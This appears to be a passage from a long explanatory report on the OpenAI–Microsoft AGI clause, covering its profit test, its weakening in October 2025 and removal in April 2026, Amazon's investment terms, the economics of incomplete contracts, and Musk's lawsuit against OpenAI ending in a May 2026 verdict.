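If the $100 billion had meant profit already earned, the test would have been easy to check but almost impossible to pass before Microsoft's access was due to end in 2030. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

The test required only the *ability* to generate profits, so it was much easier to pass than if it had required actual profits. Investors would hardly have valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in late 2025 unless they expected it to eventually make well over $100 billion. OpenAI could have cited that valuation as evidence that it was close to sufficient AGI. Microsoft could have answered that investors were paying for systems OpenAI had not built yet. Both arguments are reasonable, so the $100 billion threshold alone would not have prevented a dispute.

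The threshold may also have risen. If the test was based on what investors were actually entitled to, the first 20% increase in Microsoft's cap would have added at least $12 billion to the profits OpenAI had to show.

More seriously, the profit test undermined the purpose of the AGI clause. In 2019 OpenAI had separated AGI from its ordinary commercial technology so that the nonprofit could decide what to do with it. Under a contract with both tests, OpenAI could withhold AGI from Microsoft only after showing that it would be an enormous commercial success.

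The profit test could have had perverse results. Suppose OpenAI built a system that met the Charter's definition but judged it too dangerous to sell. If "ability" meant what the system would earn if OpenAI sold it without restriction, the system might still have passed. If the test counted only the profits OpenAI realistically expected, withholding the system would have reduced the forecast to zero, and Microsoft would have kept its right to the technology. OpenAI would have faced the same problem if it had chosen to give AGI away or sell it at cost, although either would have fitted its mission better than making $100 billion.

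In Microsoft's defence, the original clause was one-sided. Six directors, who had reason to declare AGI early, could end Microsoft's access to technology in which it had invested $13 billion and on which it had built many of its products. Some check on that power was reasonable, and the profit test at least ensured that Microsoft would not lose access to a system that could never repay its investment.

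OpenAI could have offered a different check, under which Microsoft would lose access as soon as an independent body confirmed the capability finding and would receive cash for any part of its capped return it had not yet collected. That would have protected Microsoft's investment without giving it control over AGI. But Microsoft would probably have refused. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, and cash would not have helped Microsoft sell Copilot if its models were outdated and its rivals had newer ones.

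## How the AGI clause was renegotiated and removed, 2024 to 2026

By late 2024 Microsoft had good reason to want the AGI clause removed, because many of its products depended on OpenAI's models. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business and needed Microsoft's consent. The companies weakened the clause in October 2025 and removed it in April 2026. OpenAI never formally declared AGI in that time, so the clause never took effect.

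### What each company could do to the other

OpenAI was under more time pressure. It would have missed out on as much as $10 billion without converting its business by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes the nearly year-long talks with Microsoft as the main obstacle to completing the restructuring.

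Microsoft had come to rely on a supplier it did not control. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported from the trial. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. If OpenAI withdrew its newest technology, Microsoft's own AI teams would already be behind.

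In mid-2025, the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent, a system that writes software largely by itself. This would have been hard to square with the Charter's definition, which covers most economically valuable work, because programming is only one occupation. OpenAI might have argued that a system able to write any program can automate most of what people do at a computer. Microsoft would have replied that this describes what the system might lead to, and that some jobs, such as nursing and roofing, aren't done at a computer.

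The threat could worry Microsoft even if it was legally unsound, because a lawsuit could have taken years, and businesses deciding whether to buy Copilot would have wondered whether it would ever get another new model. Nolan reports that Microsoft feared this sort of premature declaration. But carrying out the threat would have badly hurt OpenAI too. It still ran on Microsoft's data centres, and it would have had to ask Microsoft to approve its restructuring just after cutting it off.

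The 2023 profit test also weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had to approve OpenAI's method for showing that its systems could generate enough profit. OpenAI probably had to pass both the capability test and the profit test, in which case a coding agent alone would not have been enough.

The clause also gave OpenAI a reason not to define AGI too clearly. In June 2025 WIRED reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which sorted AI systems into successive stages. Some of WIRED's sources said the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. For example, if OpenAI had described a coding agent as an intermediate stage, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute a later claim that such an agent was AGI.

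OpenAI denied that it had withheld the paper to protect the partnership. Companies shelve papers for many reasons, and outsiders can't tell which applied here. Still, a lab that might gain billions of dollars from how "AGI" is defined has a clear interest in keeping the definition flexible, even though regulators and researchers would benefit from a precise one.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new contract on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. OpenAI (2025) said it could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and remain the only cloud provider selling access to OpenAI's models through an API (a connection for other companies' software).

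The larger change was to Microsoft's rights after AGI. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The original clause was meant to keep those models from Microsoft. A verified declaration of AGI would now end Microsoft's exclusivity but not its access. OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails were or who would judge whether they were appropriate.

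Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI included models meant only for internal use or research in this category. If OpenAI sold AGI, Microsoft could therefore use it through 2032, but if OpenAI kept AGI internal, Microsoft's rights to it would end on verification. Nolan reads the terms as denying Microsoft the weights of research models (the numbers a model learns in training) even before verification.

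In this respect, the new contract was arguably a better safety measure than the old one. Under the original clause, OpenAI could have withheld AGI from Microsoft while selling it to everyone else. Now it could do so only by also keeping AGI off the market, which is roughly what a cautious lab would want to do with a system it considered dangerous. But OpenAI would first have to convince the panel that the unreleased system was AGI.

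OpenAI would also keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The share was about 20%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, so Microsoft's share for that year would be about $7.2 billion. OpenAI therefore still had a strong financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to want the panel to reject the declaration.

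Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would have to stay below limits on computing power. OpenAI said only that these limits were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. Computing power, unlike AGI, is measurable, so the companies were evidently able to write a measurable trigger when they needed one to divide up their commercial interests.

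The rest of the deal had little to do with AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies and release certain models for anyone to download. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst quoted by Nolan, called the loss of cloud exclusivity a major concession by Microsoft, but thought Microsoft got more in return. He noted that Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing anyway.

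### A panel without names

Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose who would sit on the expert panel or how they would choose its members, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that they published neither the panel's criteria nor a definition of AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made it clear that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

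The contract contained a definition, since the companies referred to it the following February. They may have kept the vague 2019 wording or written something more precise.

How the panel's members were appointed mattered as much as the definition of AGI. In commercial arbitration, a common method is for each side to pick one member and for those two to pick a third. Under that method, the third member's opinion of AGI would have been worth billions of dollars a year. Most experts have worked for AI labs, own shares in them or have taken a public position on AGI, so it would have been hard to find one acceptable to both companies.

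The panel's role was also narrow. OpenAI said the panel would verify a declaration of AGI, and nothing suggests that it could start an inquiry on its own. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, the panel would have had nothing to verify. Microsoft would have had little reason to complain, because its exclusive rights would have continued.

In a podcast late in 2025, Altman said that "we built AGI", but that people hadn't really noticed and it had not changed the world much, according to Reuters. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft treated this informal remark as a declaration of AGI under their agreement. Nadella had earlier suggested a far more demanding test for AI's success, which was that the world economy would grow by 10% a year. The two men might have looked at the same system and disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived or was still years away.

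### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, including up to $50 billion from Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that their partnership was still in place. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and "the process for determining if it has been achieved" remained the same.

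It lasted exactly two months. A dispute over cloud services led the companies to renegotiate. Microsoft worried that OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud might break the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which relays The Information's reporting. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes in person over several weeks. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not go to court.

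OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

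OpenAI did not mention AGI in the announcement. Foley and Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and OpenAI later confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. OpenAI also did not mention the "safety guardrails" for models built after AGI. They may remain in the contract, which the companies have not published.

OpenAI did not disclose the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the $38 billion figure to one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue.

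The table sets out what Microsoft was entitled to under three versions of the contract.

| | 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, then an expert panel verifies it | No one needs to |
| Models before AGI | One model, exclusively for a year | Exclusive rights | Non-exclusive rights through 2032 |
| Models after AGI | None | Rights through 2032, with guardrails | Non-exclusive rights through 2032 |
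| Research methods before AGI | Unknown | Yes, through 2030 at the latest | Unknown |
| Research methods after AGI | Unknown | Rights end once the panel verifies AGI | Unknown |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue before AGI | Unknown | About 20% | About 20% through 2030, up to the cap |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue after AGI | Unknown | Ends once the panel verifies AGI | The same as before AGI |

By April 2026, Microsoft had already secured rights to the AGI models. The April deal removed the rest of the clause, mainly the risk of losing exclusivity and the revenue share.

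### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have contained the opposite kind of AGI trigger, one that released money when OpenAI reached a milestone. Amazon paid $15 billion up front and committed another $35 billion. The Information reported that the conditions for the second payment could include OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the payment as contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

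Amazon's securities filings confirm part of this. According to GeekWire, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but would have to buy them if OpenAI prepared for a public listing or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon would have five business days to pay for all the remaining shares. Amazon redacted the definition of that event, so outsiders can't check whether it was AGI.

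Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took the remark as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But the remark covers only deals that end at AGI, so it doesn't rule out one that pays out at AGI.

Amazon finished paying for its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July 2026. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that it sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June. Amazon did not say why. An OpenAI stock market listing is very unlikely to have forced it to pay. OpenAI filed confidentially to list on 8 June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but Amazon's deadline would have fallen no earlier than five business days after a public filing, which OpenAI had not made.

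The redacted event doesn't fit the payments well either. It would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon paid in at least two parts. A single event could explain both payments only if it happened in the last days of June. It seems more likely that Amazon bought at least some of the shares by choice, or that the companies changed the terms. There is no evidence that a finding of AGI released any of the money.

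If the hidden milestone was AGI, it did nothing to make AGI safer. The original Microsoft clause at least left the nonprofit free to decide what to do with the technology. Paying a lab for reaching AGI rewards it for getting there sooner and for claiming to have done so. But Amazon's contract was much easier to enforce than most of labs' safety promises. Either company could ask a court to order the other to carry out the contract, and each waived its right to a jury.

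### Why the clause was worth selling

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves open what should happen in some circumstances or depends on facts that a court can't readily check. Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for work on contracts, studied how parties deal with these gaps. They can't write down every contingency, so they renegotiate when a gap starts to matter, and the result depends on what each could do if the talks failed. The AGI clause was extremely incomplete because it depended on a word that the parties understood differently, so in practice OpenAI would have started a very expensive dispute by invoking it.

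Such a right tends to get sold because the other party will pay to remove it. In an example with invented figures, a software company has a 10% chance of losing $100 billion because its partner declares AGI. If the company cares only about the average outcome, it will pay up to $10 billion to remove the clause.

For a sale to happen, the partner must also accept the price. If the partner would gain the whole $100 billion, the clause is worth $10 billion to it as well, and no price leaves both better off. But breaking up a partnership usually destroys value. If lawsuits and lost customers would cut the partner's gain to $60 billion, the clause is worth only $6 billion to the partner, and any price between $6 billion and $10 billion leaves both better off.

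The gain from a sale grows as AGI becomes more likely. At a 40% chance of AGI, the clause is worth $24 billion to the partner and costs the software company $40 billion. The companies can then share $16 billion by removing it, compared with $4 billion before, so companies are most likely to remove a clause like this shortly before it would apply.

The two companies' calculation also leaves out the public, whom the clause protects if it lets a nonprofit hold back a dangerous system. If this protection would be worth $50 billion when AGI arrived, a 10% chance of AGI gives it an expected value of $5 billion. The clause is then worth $11 billion to the partner and the public together, more than the software company would pay to remove it. It ought to stay, but the companies will still agree to remove it because the public is not a party to the contract.

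The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were supposed to represent the public, and they could have refused to trade the clause away. They have not published how they valued it. They may have concluded that a well-funded OpenAI under a nonprofit's control did more for the mission than a vague contract term, or they may have been thinking mainly about the restructuring.

### Does the record fit?

Microsoft's executives accepted the clause in 2019, when they regarded AGI as a fantasy, and pressed to remove it once OpenAI's executives were talking about declaring AGI. OpenAI traded away most of its rights under the clause when it needed Microsoft's consent and billions of dollars depended on meeting a year-end deadline.

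The clause's price is much harder to determine, because the companies never priced it separately and each made several concessions at once in October 2025. Better figures exist for the April 2026 deal, which capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The cap is expected to save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030 compared with the earlier terms, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. Microsoft could therefore have expected about $135 billion without the cap, as long as no panel verified AGI, and can now expect at most $38 billion.

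If the risk of AGI verification were Microsoft's only reason to accept this swap, it would have to consider verification likely. Suppose the panel either verifies AGI at once, and Microsoft gets nothing more, or does not verify it before 2031, and Microsoft gets the full $135 billion. If *p* is the chance of verification, a risk-neutral Microsoft breaks even when (1 − *p*) × $135 billion = $38 billion, so *p* is about 72%. If verification came later, Microsoft would collect some money first, and *p* would have to be higher.

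Microsoft is unlikely to have put the chance so high, given Nadella's views on what would count as AGI. The clause probably explains only part of the price. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, which could be worth a lot. It may also have thought the $135 billion unrealistic, since OpenAI would need $675 billion of revenue to pay it at a 20% share. And Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, so it gets back some of whatever OpenAI saves.

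Microsoft also needed OpenAI less by then. It had invested $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to GeekWire, and offered Anthropic's Claude models in its office software. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. A company with another good supplier loses less if an AGI clause is triggered, so it should concede less to remove the clause.

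### Did the clause serve OpenAI well as leverage?

On a more favourable view, the clause served its purpose. OpenAI gave up little to get it in 2019 and later traded it for things it needed more. By mid-2026 OpenAI had its new structure, could sell through any cloud provider, and had a cap on its payments to Microsoft. Without the threat of an AGI declaration, Microsoft might have asked for much more than a 27% stake.

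*OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible to regain control of its technology, and Microsoft had to take that seriously. But it is hard to tell how much this threat influenced Microsoft. Microsoft had other reasons to approve the restructuring, which turned its capped claim into ordinary shares worth about $135 billion. Microsoft also lacked the capacity to supply all of OpenAI's computing, so it may have given up cloud exclusivity anyway.

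Any leverage the clause gave OpenAI mostly benefited the company. The clause was originally meant to leave the nonprofit free to decide what to do with AGI, and OpenAI could not trade that freedom for commercial terms and also keep it. The nonprofit gained indirectly through its 26% stake. Its safety committee can still halt a release, but the published terms do not specify whether it could withhold a model from Microsoft.

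OpenAI and Microsoft could have fixed the trigger instead of removing it. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, in which investors take on the risk of storms and floods in return for payments. Early bonds were vague, and one reinsurer fought its bondholders for five years over a 2008 hurricane. The industry then moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a given place. Similarly, buyers of experimental drugs promise extra payments if the US regulator approves a treatment by a set date.

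AGI can't be measured directly the way wind speed can, and no regulator certifies it. A system might pass any single test and still be unable to do most jobs. But OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on a set of tests or a fixed list of occupations, with a date for measuring wages and a named outside body to run the comparison. That would have taken a good deal of work and left Microsoft facing a clearer risk, whereas deleting the clause was simpler and suited both companies.

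### "I do think we're there"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI did not repeat the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, Altman had said AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term and that he had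 been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

Because the clause had been removed, Brockman's opinion about AGI had no effect on Microsoft's rights under the April 2026 contract. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have studied every word that he, as OpenAI's president, said about AGI, and OpenAI's own lawyers would probably have advised him to say nothing.

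Under the original clause, Brockman's remark alone would have changed nothing, because the nonprofit's board decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. If the board had agreed with him, Microsoft would have had rights only to OpenAI's earlier models, not to AGI, and OpenAI could have sold Astra to Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft would surely have contested the finding. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating work with many steps. Those scores don't show how people would do on the same tasks, but they hardly prove that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI also left one of its own benchmarks of economically valuable work out of the launch. Microsoft could also have quoted Altman's comments to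 argue that the directors had nothing definite to find.

After the 2023 amendment, OpenAI would probably also have had to pass the profit test. Microsoft could have cited OpenAI's own projections, which SmartAsset reports as nearly $280 billion of negative free cash flow between 2026 and 2030. Microsoft had no reason to approve a method for the test that favored OpenAI, so the two companies would most likely have gone to court or renegotiated.

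Under the October 2025 contract, OpenAI would have had to make the formal declaration that Brockman avoided. The declaration alone would apparently have lifted the computing limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI. The expert panel would then have had to judge whether Astra was AGI. If the panel had agreed with Brockman, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's future revenue and more than four years of rights to OpenAI's research methods, but it would have kept the right to use Astra through 2032.

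## Musk v. OpenAI and the question of who can sue

Only OpenAI and Microsoft were parties to the AGI clause, but in February 2024 Elon Musk asked a court to apply it. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, donated tens of millions of dollars to it and left its board in 2018, and he believed it had broken the promises that led him to donate. His lawsuits are the main attempt so far to enforce an AI lab's founding promises in court. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise.

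### The request to have GPT-4 declared AGI

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) relied on a "Founding Agreement" from 2015, under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. Musk had no single signed document containing this agreement, so he pieced it together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and from emails, including one in which Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology, to which Musk replied, "Agree on all."

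Musk argued that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was AGI, and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. He asked the court to declare this of both GPT-4 and Q*, a system OpenAI was reportedly developing. As evidence he cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI.

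This was weak evidence that GPT-4 met the contract's work-based definition of AGI. Passing the bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer, and the researchers had called GPT-4 an incomplete version of AGI.

Musk also faced the problem that OpenAI's board had the authority to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. He alleged that the directors who took over after Altman's return in November 2023 were "captured, conflicted, and compliant", and would put off the decision forever to protect Microsoft. Microsoft worried instead that the board would declare AGI too early. Both worries were reasonable, because the board's incentives depended on who sat on it. But even if Musk was right about the new directors, he was asking a judge to make a decision that the contract had given to the board. He also had not sued Microsoft, and courts are reluctant to take away a company's contract rights in a case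 it isn't part of.

OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024) and argued that the founding agreement was "make-believe" (Law360, 2024). Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and gave no reason. He kept the right to sue again (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2024). No court ever ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

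### What a charitable trust is

Musk sued again in August 2024, this time in federal court, and Microsoft also became a defendant. His central claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). Neither claim required him to prove that OpenAI had built AGI.

A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a donor who showed an intention to create a trust. Suppose a donor gives a hospital $1 million. If she attaches no instructions, the hospital can spend the money on anything within its general purposes, including a car park. If she gives it specifically for malaria research and the hospital accepts, the hospital holds the money in trust for that research, and spending it on a car park would be a breach.

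OpenAI argued that Musk's money was the first kind of gift. Musk said he gave it on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. But OpenAI already described itself in much this way. A donor who imposes such conditions is hard to distinguish from one who simply approves of the charity as it is, unless he writes the conditions down.

### Why a donor's right to sue is contested

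Even if a trust existed, it was unclear whether Musk could enforce it. Traditionally, attorneys general, rather than donors, police charities on the public's behalf. This is because donors have given their money away, often in return for a tax deduction, and a charity might spend much of its income on lawyers if every disappointed donor could sue.

The argument for letting donors sue is that attorneys general can't watch every charity closely, whereas a large donor usually knows what the charity promised and cares whether it delivers. California's Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), which allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, to sue as well. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over UCLA's failure to appoint a qualified surgeon to a professorship the donor had endowed.

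The *Restatement of Trusts*, a legal summary that American judges often follow, also changed its position on donors. Its second edition, from 1959, excluded them from the list of people who could sue, but the relevant part of the third edition, from 2012, includes them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had accepted OpenAI's restructuring on conditions, and Musk wanted a court to undo it. If donors can sue, a single donor may be able to overturn a settlement that public officials negotiated on the public's behalf. But officials can also settle for too little. Donor suits seem a sensible supplement to public enforcement when a gift was large and its terms were clear, because few people could bring such a case and a court would know what to enforce. Musk's gifts were certainly large, but their terms were much less clear.

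### The rulings before the trial

Musk first asked the court to block the restructuring while the case continued. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and said it was a "stretch" to claim that Musk faced irreparable harm. She also asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer answered that Musk and Altman's relationship at the time was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

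In March, the judge refused to block the restructuring because whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she wrote that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip" towards Musk, and she offered him an early trial. Fortune (2025) treats the existence of a trust as the question on which the whole case depended.

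On 15 January 2026 she rejected OpenAI's request for a ruling without a trial (summary judgment). A judge can grant one only if no important fact is in dispute, and must read the evidence in the other side's favour. In the ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, she therefore found that Musk had a case to argue, not that he would win.

Gonzalez Rogers settled one legal question for her own court by holding that Musk could sue as a donor. OpenAI had objected that his $38 million came through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds, and that he gave up any legal interest in the money once he paid it into them. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, while the donor recommends which charities should receive it. The judge disagreed with OpenAI because Musk had recommended it and the funds had followed his advice. She added that the opposite rule would make a great many charitable trusts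 harder to enforce.

She left three factual questions for trial: whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, when he discovered or should have discovered the alleged breach, and whether Microsoft knew it was helping OpenAI break a duty to its donors. On the third question, she cited a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote that he couldn't imagine that big donors had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

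### Did OpenAI make the promise?

Musk's best evidence came from late 2017. That September he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman also sent word that he would like to continue with it. In November, after another meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He wrote that if they switched to a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie", and predicted that Musk would be able to say "correctly" that they had not been honest with him.

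OpenAI says it never made the promise. The day after the ruling, it published longer extracts from the same documents in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to notes of a September 2017 call, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that "is B-corp or C-corp or something". Both are kinds of for-profit company, and Musk's court filing had quoted only the philanthropic part. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) adds that Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies the same month. OpenAI says the talks failed because he wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the company.

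OpenAI also has an explanation for Brockman's notes. It says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit formally to the nonprofit, on terms that included giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to leave for a time. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then set up a for-profit without him, so they never accepted. This is a natural reading of "cannot say that we are committed", which sounds more like declining to make a promise than planning to break one.

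OpenAI has an even stronger defense on open source. Its certificate of incorporation said only that it would "seek to" open source its technology "when applicable". Musk also agreed when Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share science".

Still, Altman's and Brockman's messages plainly encouraged Musk to think that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, while Brockman privately wanted something else. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. These facts might support a complaint that the two men misled him, but they are weaker evidence that he had attached a permanent condition to his gifts. OpenAI pointed out that he had already made most of those gifts by the time of the messages.

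The two sides also disagreed about what it meant to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said the nonprofit still exists, controls the business and owns a large stake in it. Musk's lawyers called the nonprofit a "shell", because in 2019 OpenAI had moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. The comparison captures the scale of the change, but it leaves out that the nonprofit still owns about a quarter of the for-profit and appoints its directors.

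### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 30 April Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had relied on his understanding of the mission and a review of the corporate charter. He said, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit."

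A charitable trust doesn't need a signed contract, so this admission did not by itself defeat Musk's claim. But it left him relying on emails and his own memory to prove specific terms, and the charter he had reviewed did not forbid a nonprofit from owning a business. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury that no testimony or document showed any restriction on his gifts. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), she mocked the idea that conditions attached years ago had given him "perpetual rights over OpenAI".

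Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, unwind the restructuring, and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over as much as $134 billion. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced that much of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Musk asked for the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. Molo, Musk's lawyer, answered the point that the nonprofit was already rich by arguing that a thief who takes $1 million from a bank can't use the $100 million he left behind as a defense.

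### Too late

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the verdict interrupted Wazzan an hour into his testimony on remedies, which the judge was hearing without the jury. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was the judge's, and she immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

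A limitation period is the time a person has to sue after a wrong, or in some cases after discovering it. According to FindLaw's account of the verdict, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Since he filed in August 2024, his trust claim was late if he knew or should have known of the breach before August 2021.

Musk already knew a good deal by then. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. When the company launched, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, 11 months before the cut-off, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", which is close to what he later alleged in court.

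Musk replied that OpenAI changed gradually and hid how much it had changed. Altman had told him that investors should "never expect a profit", and the January ruling found no evidence that Altman gave him details of the profit cap or told him that almost all of the nonprofit's assets had moved. The total cap turned out to be more than $250 billion. Musk's lawyers argued that the breach was complete, or that he became aware of it, only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which they said removed the caps. That deal only loosened the caps, which OpenAI removed in 2025. The argument has some force, but Musk had good reason to start asking questions by the time he was publicly complaining that the charity had been captured.

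Molo called the winning defence "technical" and stressed that the jury made no finding on charitable trust. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the result a "substantive" decision that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt is right that the jury rejected Musk's account of when he knew, but, as Molo said, it did not decide whether Musk created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether Microsoft helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also didn't reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which alleged that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival AI business.

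### The state of the appeal

Musk announced that he would appeal, warning that the case set a precedent "to loot charities". His appeal will be difficult because higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when he knew is a factual question. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot".

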